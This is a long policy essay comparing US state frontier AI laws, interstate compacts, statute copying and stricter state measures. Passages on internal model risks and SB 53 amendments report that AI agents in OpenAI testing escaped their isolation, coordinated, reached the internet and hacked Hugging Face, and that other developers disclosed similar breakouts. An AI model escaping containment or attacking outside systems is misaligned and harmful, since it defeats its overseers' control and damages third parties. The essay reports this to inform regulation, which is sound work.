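Large states probably gain less from a shared regulator, because they can afford their own specialists and few national insurers would skip California's market to avoid a separate filing. Frontier AI could be somewhat different. The people who can judge a developer's evidence about loss of control are scarce and expensive, so even California might benefit from sharing them. A joint technical staff seems to me a better argument for a compact than the saving in paperwork, which would be small for a few rich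 companies.

The membership record still counts against a compact. The insurance compact could be useful without California and New York because the remaining states made up a large market. A frontier AI compact, like a uniform act, would do little for developers without those two states, so its activation threshold would have to depend on which states joined. But three legislatures would be enough to start it.

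### A compact that did not bind

The Multistate Tax Compact began as an attempt to keep Congress from intervening in state taxation. In 1957 the Uniform Law Commission produced an act for dividing a company's income among the states where it operates, but few states adopted it. Congress then studied the subject, and from 1965 its members proposed bills that would have limited the states' taxing powers. State officials responded with the compact, which included the Commission's formula.

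The formula averages the percentages of a company's property, payroll and sales that are in the state. Suppose a company has $10 million of income, with 10% of its property, 10% of its payroll and 40% of its sales in California. The average is 20%, so California can tax $2 million of the income. The compact let companies choose between this formula and the member state's own formula.

California joined in 1974. In 1993 its legislature changed the state's own formula to count sales twice, and said the change applied despite the compact. Under that formula, the four figures for the company in the example average 25%, and California can tax $2.5 million. Gillette and five other companies said they still had the right to choose the compact's formula, and claimed refunds of about $34 million. In 2012 an appeals court agreed, holding that California could not take away that choice while it remained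 a member. The legislature repealed the compact the same year.

In the California Supreme Court's *The Gillette Company v. Franchise Tax Board* (2015), the justices unanimously reversed that decision. They decided that the compact had never been a binding contract. To reach this conclusion they used signs of a binding compact that the U.S. Supreme Court had listed in a 1985 banking case, *Northeast Bancorp*:

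- the states owe each other obligations
- each state's law takes effect only if the others act
- no state can change its law alone
- a joint body has real regulatory power.

The tax compact had none of these in a meaningful form. California's promise to offer the formula benefited companies but gave the other member states nothing they could enforce. The tax commission could study, recommend and publish, but its regulations were only advisory. The commission itself told the court that the compact was advisory and resembled a model law.

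The members had acted accordingly. Florida deleted the articles containing the formula and the right to choose it, and in 1972 the commission resolved that Florida was still a member "in good standing". The insurance commission later refused to admit Florida over much smaller changes. By the end of 2015, only seven of the tax compact's 16 members still used the equally weighted formula.

Courts in Oregon, Texas and Minnesota also found that the compact was not binding. Michigan's highest court sided with a taxpayer in 2014, but the legislature retroactively overturned that result the next year, according to *California Supreme Court Holds Multistate Tax Compact is Not Binding*, a note from the tax consultancy Ryan. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Gillette's appeal in October 2016, the tax writer Cole reported.

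Under the 1978 decision, the tax compact did not need Congress's consent, partly because its commission had no real power and its members remained free to act as they chose. *Gillette* held that the compact did not bind its members, for much the same reasons. A compact strong enough to hold California to a common text is therefore more likely to need consent from Congress, which has not managed to pass its own frontier AI law.

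A compact can still bind its member states without needing Congress's consent. The need for consent depends on whether states gain power at the federal government's expense, while the test in *Gillette* concerns what they owe one another. California, New York and Illinois could take on a real obligation by promising to accept each other's incident reports, without taking any power from federal agencies. The insurance compact is an existing example, since its commission makes binding decisions and operates without Congress's consent. But Congress decided in 1945 to leave most insurance regulation to the states, an advantage that an AI compact would lack. Colorado's highest court has also limited how much power a state can delegate to the insurance commission, in *Amica v. Wertz* (2020).

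### What a frontier AI compact could contain

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a frontier AI compact between states, and no legislature appears to be considering one. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "compact" in a different sense. It calls for strong federal standards that preserve state authority, which would be a bargain between Washington and the states, whereas the Compact Clause concerns agreements between states.

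The outline below illustrates what the main articles might be. It borrows from the three frontier laws and from the insurance and tax compacts.

1. **Start.** The compact takes effect when California, New York and Illinois have all enacted it. Other states can join afterwards.
2. **Common text.** Members use the same definitions, framework topics, categories of incident and reporting deadlines. No member can change these alone.
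3. **Commission.** Each member appoints one commissioner. Decisions need a majority of the members, and that majority must also represent most of the members' combined population.
4. **Single filing.** A developer sends each report to the commission once, and every member accepts it. Members keep confidential reports confidential.
5. **Interpretation.** The commission publishes rules on what counts as a reportable incident. A member can reject a rule within 90 days.
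6. **Powers the states keep.** Attorneys general enforce the law. Each state decides its own penalties and whether to require audits.
7. **Federal law.** A report under an equivalent or stricter federal regime satisfies the compact, and the compact gives way if Congress legislates.
8. **Leaving.** A member can withdraw by repealing its statute and giving a year's notice.

The voting rule in Article 3 comes from the tax compact. When California joined that compact in 1974, its statute said the state would automatically leave if the commission stopped requiring majorities of both members and population, or if it brought binding arbitration between states into force. California has more people than New York and Illinois combined, so in a compact of those three states the rule would give it a veto, though it would still need one other state to pass anything. New York and Illinois might resent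 these terms, but California might refuse to join on weaker ones.

#### Whether this compact would need consent

Most of the outline does well under the 1978 test. California, New York and Illinois already require frameworks and incident reports on their own authority, so the compact would not give them a new power over developers. A single commission receiving the reports would be similar to the tax arrangement the Court approved, in which a joint commission audited companies at states' request.

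Article 5 is riskier because it lets the commission make rules that take effect unless a state objects. In the tax compact, rules had no force until a state adopted them. The 90-day right of rejection narrows this difference but does not remove it. However, the Court said that a commission's powers matter only to the extent that they strengthen states relative to the federal government, and a rule about which incidents to report to the states would hardly do that. The drafters could reduce the risk by requiring each state's agency to adopt a rule before it takes effect there, but some agencies would be slow or refuse.

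Article 7, which builds on the federal-equivalence provisions of the three state laws, would help because it leaves Congress free to take over. A compact that excluded federal standards would look much more like an attempt to compete with the federal government.

The federal government could still object that frontier AI involves national security and foreign affairs, and that three states acting together would in effect be setting national policy. The companies in the tax case made related arguments about foreign relations and about states outside the compact. The Court rejected them mainly because each state could have done the same things alone. That reasoning seems to fit reporting rules well, but it would be a poor fit for a commission that could negotiate with foreign governments or stop a developer from releasing a model.

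This version probably would not need congressional consent, though a lawsuit is likely enough that the states should plan for one. If the drafters removed the right to reject rules and made members stay for ten years, consent would look much more necessary. The states would then be asking Congress to approve a strong state regulator for an industry that Congress itself has struggled to regulate.

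The outline also has most of the features that the tax compact lacked. Each member has a specific obligation to the others, which is to accept the single filing. The compact starts only when all three have acted, no member can edit the common text, and the commission does more than advise. A California court would have good reasons to distinguish it from the compact in *Gillette*. The court might still hesitate to enforce the compact over a conflicting law that the legislature passed later, because *Gillette* left open whether a compact that Congress has not approved always overrides other state law.

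Drafters could remove some of that doubt by stating in the compact that it is a contract, that no member may amend it alone, and that any member that does so loses the benefit of the shared filing. The tax compact did not expressly ban such changes. Its members were free to leave, but the court treated whether they could stay and change the terms as a separate question.

### Sharing reports without a compact

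States could get some of the benefits of a joint commission much sooner by sharing the reports they already receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York do this through an existing platform for financial regulation, which would give states a secure channel for confidential safety reports.

The proposal builds on New York's decision to put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and already handles confidential company information. The RAISE Act also gives the department broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

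Narayan is particularly worried about models that developers use internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them instances of an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. People outside a company often know little about such systems, so the confidential reports that states receive could be especially valuable.

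If regulators in several states read the same reports, they could compare how they interpret the law before they issue conflicting guidance. A state without a frontier law could also learn about risks that its companies and hospitals may face. The tax and boundary cases suggest that states can exchange this information without Congress's consent, since doing so hardly adds to their power relative to the federal government.

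Sharing would not spare developers any work at first, because they would still have to file in each state. Each legislature could fix this by adding a short clause that treats a report to a listed state as a report to its own agency, much as the laws already do for federal reporting regimes. Courts have generally upheld matching clauses like these. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a uniform law, which 41 states and Puerto Rico had enacted, under which states help one another obtain witnesses for criminal trials.

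States could share staff in the same way. The Multistate Tax Commission audits companies for states that request it, using each state's own rules. A small technical team could examine developers' filings on the same basis, so Illinois could ask for help with one company without giving up any authority. Member states have valued this practical help enough to keep the tax commission going, even though most of them dropped the common formula.

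Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle. California and New York law protects these reports, but a state without a frontier law may not exempt them from its public-records law. Before New York sends such a state a report about how someone might steal a model's weights, it needs to know that a journalist or rival company can't obtain the report with a records request.

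## The case for copying one statute

New York rewrote its frontier AI law to follow California's SB 53 within six months of its signing, and Illinois passed its own version that summer. Neither state needed a drafting committee or an interstate compact. So far, only copying has produced matching frontier AI laws, and its supporters want more states to do it.

The most prominent supporter is Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who calls the plan "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states would pass laws that mirror each other until together they worked as a national standard, without waiting for Congress.

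### OpenAI's argument

Lehane explained the plan in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (May 2026). OpenAI was trying to get "a bunch of the big states" to adopt the same rules, and he spoke of a "critical mass" without giving a number. He said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass.

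The strategy followed the example of data privacy, where Congress never passed a general law and technology lobbyists instead got near-identical laws through many statehouses. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as favoring the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time, partly because they would give the public more confidence in AI.

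He was more specific in July, nine days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, names the elements that states should share:

- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that the developer makes public
- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits.

Only Illinois's law has all of these. California's SB 53 has no audit requirement, and New York removed its own to match. A state that copied SB 53 exactly today would therefore not meet all of OpenAI's standard. OpenAI praised all three laws in its July statement, but in effect it asked other states to converge on Illinois's.

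Lehane accepts that sponsors often add provisions to win votes, but warns that too many additions would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. The patchwork would be hard for regulators to enforce and confusing for consumers, and developers would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety. He also wants states to leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews of models to federal experts with access to classified systems.

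The point about wasted money is weaker than it sounds, because Lehane is especially worried about start-ups and small companies, and the heaviest duties in these laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by a group that lobbies for start-ups, argues that rules for the largest models still affect the small companies that build on them. That could happen if developers passed on their compliance costs, but writing reports and hiring an auditor cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

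The enforcement argument seems stronger. A small state's attorney general may have nobody on staff who understands loss of control. If the state's law uses the same definitions as California's, that office can learn from what California has already worked out.

OpenAI regards matching state laws as second-best. Lehane writes that a national framework would serve the country better, and that Congress could build one more easily from state laws that already agree. In September the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that political groups backed by OpenAI's president were spending heavily on a federal framework that would override state rules. If a legislator copies SB 53 at OpenAI's urging, some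 of the same people will probably support replacing the copy with federal law later.

### How a legislature copies a statute

Nobody holds copyright in a state's statutes, so any legislator can ask the legislature's drafting staff to turn SB 53 into a local bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom, in his signing statement, described the law as a blueprint for other states.

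The staff can't copy every word, because some provisions depend on California's institutions. They have to replace the Office of Emergency Services with an agency in their own state and exempt incident reports from that state's public-records law. Two Illinois bills from early 2026, SB 3312 and HB 4799, would have amended the state's Freedom of Information Act to protect what the attorney general learns about incidents, according to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

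Legislators rarely find these texts on their own. Sponsors of similar bills compare drafts, and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, has led a working group on AI for legislators from dozens of states. Advocacy groups and companies suggest wording, testify and endorse bills. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois bill.

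OpenAI has been expanding its own team for this work. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes three hires announced in September. One will run policy in the Northeast, one will work on state cyber defence, and the third, a Republican who once worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, will cover the Southeast.

A sponsor can begin with another state's text, as in a Massachusetts bill that reproduces California's. A legislature can also start with its own bill and later substitute another state's definitions. New York did this, and the substitution changed nearly everything in its bill.

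When a legislature copies another state's statute, judges often presume that it also accepted the interpretations that the original state's courts had already given. The presumption doesn't extend to later rulings. No court seems to have interpreted SB 53 before New York and Illinois copied it, so the presumption currently gives judges in those states no rulings to follow.

### How New York came to copy California

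New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than three months before SB 53 became law. The bill, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required annual independent audits. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

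The bill then needed Governor Kathy Hochul's approval. A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. The governor can, however, agree to sign if legislative leaders promise to change the law in the next session through a second bill, called a *chapter amendment*.

Hochul first offered to replace the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The talks stalled at first because she treated this as her best offer and the legislators thought it gave away too much.

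They eventually agreed to use California's text as the base and strengthen it in a few places. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and would have to report when they reasonably believed one had occurred. In their frameworks, developers would have to explain in detail how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to explain how they "approach" them. New York would also create an AI office with broader authority than California had given any agency.

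In return, the legislators gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing. Route Fifty notes that many AI companies raise and spend enormous sums while earning little revenue, and that the spending test would have reached Chinese developers that California's revenue threshold may miss.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In her memorandum, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports, and recorded the agreement to change it. The strict version therefore remained law while the legislature considered its replacement. Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

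The amendment shows how thoroughly one state can copy another's definitions. It replaced the "safety and security protocol" that the original bill required developers to publish with California's "frontier AI framework". The definition of a frontier model no longer requires that training cost more than $100 million, and it no longer covers models made by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a more powerful one.

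Some changes weakened New York's law, but another extended it to some smaller disasters. The original bill counted an event as a critical harm if it killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York adopted, starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Copying California doesn't explain everything the amendment removed, either. New York's original bill protected employees who reported safety concerns, and SB 53 also has whistleblower protections, but the amended act has none. Cooley calls this a notable departure from the California law.

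The sponsors still presented the deal as a victory. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's.

Lehane's account is similar, though he sees the result differently. He called governors "incredibly important" to OpenAI's success in both states, and said Newsom and Hochul worried that an overly strict law would hurt their states' AI economies. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

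New York gives supporters of copying good evidence that two states can align laws they wrote separately, and can do it in one legislative session. But the legislature on its own had chosen something else, and alignment required a governor with a veto and a strong preference for another state's text.

### How Illinois took up the pattern

Illinois legislators had several frontier AI bills to choose from in 2026. One of them, SB 3261, combined duties on catastrophic risk with child-protection plans and outside audits. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially seemed to back different bills. Both companies ended up supporting SB 315.

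In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety. She added that Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction by passing aligned frameworks. The following month, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, which requires annual audits.

The endorsement surprised Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for a law without audits, like California's and New York's. He told Politico that the company's work in the states before Illinois had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", and that Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". If he is right, OpenAI didn't plan for the California and New York laws to match as the start of a national standard. Dunne's impression that the three laws are a coordinated set fits Illinois better than New York.

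Other parts of the industry raised concerns. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards to guide them. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 two days later, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). The House passed it unanimously, and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

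Illinois lawmakers said they were building on the other two states' laws to create a national standard. Dougherty reports that they estimated the three states have about 20% of the country's population but about 40% of the US AI market. That estimate quantifies the critical mass Lehane described. A developer would have to give up a great deal of business to avoid all three states, although it probably wouldn't have left California even if no other state had such a law.

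### Bills in other states

Several more states considered frontier bills in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe most of the bills in the table below. Only the Massachusetts bill simply reproduces the California text. Connecticut's law covers many AI subjects and borrows one part of SB 53.

| State and bill | How it relates to SB 53 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.2630 | Reproduces the text | Not enacted; legislators are negotiating over a stricter measure in another bill |
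| Michigan HB 4668 | Closer to New York's original bill; requires an outside auditor | Not enacted; far from final approval in mid-2026 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Adds child-protection duties | Apparently not enacted |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Adds child-protection duties | Apparently not enacted |
| Utah HB 286 | Adds child-protection duties | Died in the state Senate |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Borrows the definition of catastrophic risk, to protect whistleblowers | Signed in May 2026 |

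Utah's bill had seemed likely to do well. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican and a former Google executive. The bill covered only developers of the largest models, capped penalties at $1 million, and passed its committee unanimously. In February the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to Utah lawmakers, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reports that none of the several AI regulation bills under debate had become law when the session ended on 6 March.

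Better drafting would probably not have saved the bill, since the administration wants a single federal framework and objects to state rules in general. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governors and legislatures, and Republican states have more reason to listen to this White House. Lehane suggested to Politico that AI safety laws in Republican states may put more emphasis on children. The bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee already did. So the states OpenAI still has to persuade may want the kind of extra provisions it warns against.

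Connecticut shows that a state can copy very little of a template. Maroney had tried twice to pass an AI law before SB 5 succeeded, according to LexBlog (2026). The law has 39 sections on subjects from chatbots to hiring tools. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

Connecticut's act defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), but the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists only whistleblower protections among the act's frontier AI provisions. Connecticut thus copied little of SB 53 beyond those protections, which New York left out when it copied most of the statute.

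### The Sacramento effect

A large state's law can also spread without any other legislature acting. Commentators call this the *Sacramento effect*, after California's capital. The name is modeled on the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide because running one system costs less than running several.

Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, which criticizes an earlier California proposal, argues that many companies would rather follow California's rules everywhere than keep track of different standards and risk breaking one. It cites California's 2018 privacy law, and says companies can't simply withdraw a large language model from one state as they might a self-driving car. The article objects that one state's preferences end up governing everyone. Supporters of reverse federalism welcome companies' tendency to follow one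 state's rules nationwide, and rely on it.

New York's amendment, which IAPP calls a "remarkably rapid example" of the effect, differs somewhat from Reason's account of it. Hochul and the legislature changed the law, whereas Reason describes companies changing their behaviour while the law elsewhere stays the same. The two processes can reinforce each other, because a developer that has already written a framework for California needs little extra work to comply with a copied law in New York and so has less reason to oppose it.

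How much SB 53 benefits states without a similar law depends on the duty. Developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports online, so someone in Ohio can read them as easily as someone in California. The same will be true of the redacted audit reports that Illinois requires. Incident reports, however, go confidentially to a California agency. Ohio also can't enforce SB 53, although its own consumer-protection law might apply if a developer published false statements.

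For a state like Ohio, the main benefits of copying SB 53 would therefore be receiving its own incident reports and being able to penalise a developer. It would get hardly any new public information, so California's law alone may already be enough to secure public disclosure.

### Whether the copies have to stay faithful

The main objection to copying is that a state can change the text it copies and ignore later changes to the original. When only California had acted, Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* warned that developers could face a patchwork if other states borrowed California's rules but altered the definitions and requirements.

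Two law firms writing about the same statute in the same month disagree about whether this has happened. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as essentially a national framework. The laws' main duties match, so "framework" seems more accurate for now, but a compliance officer with three sets of deadlines and forms could reasonably prefer "patchwork".

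It is even becoming harder to identify which statute to copy. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, so the next state to copy a frontier law will have to choose between those deadlines.

States that copy a statute could find it harder to keep up with later changes than to copy it the first time. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's reporting rules did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. The company now wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and expose its confidential information.

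If California agreed to the change, New York and Illinois would not automatically follow. New York's AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might make part of the change without new legislation. Illinois's legislature would probably have to pass an amendment. States that had enacted a uniform act would face the same problem, but the Uniform Law Commission could draft one amendment and send it to all of them. No organization has that job for SB 53, though a company or an advocacy group could decide to do it.

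Supporters of copying can reply that small differences hardly matter because developers will design their compliance around the provisions the laws share. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the European Union's privacy regulation. This argument works well where one law is stricter than another, as with reporting deadlines, but less well if states define an incident differently, since a developer would then have to apply several tests to the same event.

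The reply also creates a problem for reverse federalism. If developers follow the strictest rule everywhere, states don't need identical laws for developers to behave consistently nationwide. One state's extra requirement can become national practice, as Illinois's audits may. OpenAI would then have good reason to care about every addition, but it would be objecting much more to the stricter rules than to a patchwork of state laws.

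## The case for letting each state go further than the last

If every state had copied SB 53 in December 2025, no state would have a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers. Illinois added that requirement seven months later, and OpenAI now wants other states to copy Illinois. Opponents of early uniformity expect more improvements like this one. They want each state to improve on the last law before all states adopt the same text, because AI is changing quickly and legislators are new to regulating it.

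### What states would be settling on

SB 53 was already a compromise when other states began to copy it. Legislators had dropped its audit requirement, even though the audits would not have begun until 2030. A California Assembly analysis said that delay would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis (California Assembly, 2025) lists other amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers.

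Amendments to SB 53 also limited some categories of incident to events that cause harm, according to the California Assembly. So California probably meant to leave out thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. A uniform act based on SB 53 would extend that concession to every state that enacted it, and a compact would make it hard for any one state to undo.

### Anthropic's endorsements

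Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known supporter of letting states go further. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it (Anthropic, 2025). It said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on them. It later supported the laws in New York and Illinois and now supports a stricter measure in Massachusetts.

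In *The State AI Law War*, Tokmakov (2026), a California lawyer drawing on Politico's reporting, calls this strategy a ratchet because each state demands more than the one before. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, explained the company's reasons to WIRED. He said that the 2025 laws were an important start, but that the most powerful systems now call for more than disclosure and self-reporting by companies.

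The strategy also depends on Congress not overriding state laws. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. The company wanted the federal law to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

The laws have become stricter less steadily than the word "ratchet" implies. New York's final act has a shorter reporting deadline than California's and a more powerful agency, but legislators gave up audits and a ban on unsafe releases to get it. Illinois is the clearest case of a state going further, and Massachusetts could be next.

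### The Massachusetts measure

The Massachusetts Senate put its frontier AI rules into an economic development bill that also covers housing, liquor licences and happy hours. The AI section has the same title as California's act, according to the *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary* (2026) from MAPC, Greater Boston's regional planning agency.

The committee draft, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*, follows SB 53 closely, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But a developer would also have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt, and a loss of control that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Only the attorney general could sue for penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

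On outside audits, the draft only set up a commission to study the idea and report by March 2027. The Senate then adopted an amendment from Senator Rush. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) has its text, which deletes the commission and gives large developers three new duties:

- publish a risk report, updated at least every 180 days, that estimates how much catastrophic risk remains after the company's safeguards
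- hire an auditor every year to check whether the company is complying with the act
- hire independent evaluators to assess the models themselves, after each risk report and at least every 120 days.

The evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents. They would judge how dangerous the models are and whether the models could automate AI research, and they would identify anything they disagree with in the company's risk report. They would then publish their own report, redacted only for reasons such as security and trade secrets.

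The reporting and evaluation intervals don't align. A developer that updated its risk report only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, one for each report and one between reports to keep the gaps within 120 days. If it updated the report every 120 days, it would need only three.

A developer could pay its evaluators at market rates, but the payment could not depend on what they found. Evaluators would have to certify to the attorney general that they are financially independent of the company. The attorney general would have a year to write standards for evaluators, consider licensing them and look for ways to fund them. Under the amendment, the evaluation duty could start as early as 1 January 2027, so developers might have to hire evaluators before those standards exist. The amendment also moves the start of the rest of the AI chapter from 1 January 2028 to 1 July 2027,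 but the evaluation duty could still begin six months before the rest of the chapter, a mismatch legislators would need to fix.

The amendment does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to stop AI development, as Ryan notes. Publicity would be the main pressure on a company whose evaluators thought a model was too dangerous.

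#### Its chances of passing

The Massachusetts House passed its version, which has no frontier AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2, and negotiators have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a joint text. One representative had offered *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which would have required evaluations every 180 days and covered developers that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earned little revenue.

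Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the Senate's AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators. He thinks AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in, according to *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026). In November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). On 3 December the House's lead budget negotiator had similar doubts about the remaining 12, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic (Mendelsohn).

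Governor Maura Healey could also sign the bill and veto the AI section. Her own economic development proposal had no such safeguards, and she is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

### How California moved on from its own text

California has also started to add to its rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 on 21 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, and was the first major AI developer to do so. The company had lobbied against the law the year before. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the attack.

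OpenAI wants both monitoring of models in training and stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It made the request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since.

OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. A legal duty would make its rivals pay for similar safeguards. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs could create a "moat" against newer competitors, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, according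 to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

On 9 September Newsom signed two AI auditing bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). AB 1405 also requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

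The new laws seem to regulate the people who do audits. SB 53 still does not require a frontier developer to have an audit, although some headlines said the new laws require them. California has already built much of what an audit requirement would need, so a later legislature could add one fairly easily.

### Whether states learn from each other's laws

Supporters of going further can argue that states find out what works by passing different laws. They can also argue that developers follow the strictest law everywhere because they sell the same models everywhere, so that law becomes the common rule without the states having to negotiate a shared text.

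The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the first laws needed improvement. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the attack, a serious loss of control, fell outside its reporting rules because nobody had died or been injured. The Massachusetts text would probably have covered the attack, since it includes a loss of control that shows increased catastrophic risk. If every state had been bound to California's definition, all of them would have had the same gap.

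So far, though, states have learned very little about how these laws work in practice. Illinois required audits before any state had tried them on a frontier developer, and those audits do not begin until 2028. The Massachusetts Senate voted for evaluations less than three weeks after Illinois's governor signed that law. It also deleted the commission that would have studied whether audits were feasible. Legislators elsewhere did learn from Illinois that large developers would accept audits, which helps them judge what they can pass, but they have not learned whether audits make anyone safer.

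Supporters can answer that a state that waited to read Illinois's first audit reports would probably not legislate before 2029, and the models could be far more capable by then. Massachusetts's evaluations would also produce evidence quickly. If the law covered six developers, the public would have 18 to 24 evaluation reports after the first year. Legislators could use them to see how often evaluators disagree with companies, which no state can currently learn from its own law.

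This argument works only if states are willing to repeal rules that fail. If each state only adds to the last one's law, a requirement that produces little except paperwork could spread as easily as a useful one. The Massachusetts measure would be a better experiment if it had an expiry date or required a review of what the evaluations found.

### When the strictest rule becomes the common one

Tokmakov argues that most software companies can't separate their products by state, so "the strictest applicable state becomes the de facto product spec". Whether this holds for frontier developers depends on the duty. The table sorts the main duties in the Massachusetts text by whether a company could confine them to that state.

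| Duty in the Massachusetts text | Could a developer confine it to Massachusetts? |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of its models | Hardly, because it sells the same models elsewhere and the evaluators publish their report |
| Public risk report | No, because anyone can read it online |
| Report of an incident to the attorney general | Yes |
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Yes |
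| Payment of penalties | Yes, because only the Massachusetts attorney general can sue for them |

Ohio would therefore benefit from the evaluations without a law of its own but, as with SB 53, would not receive incident reports.

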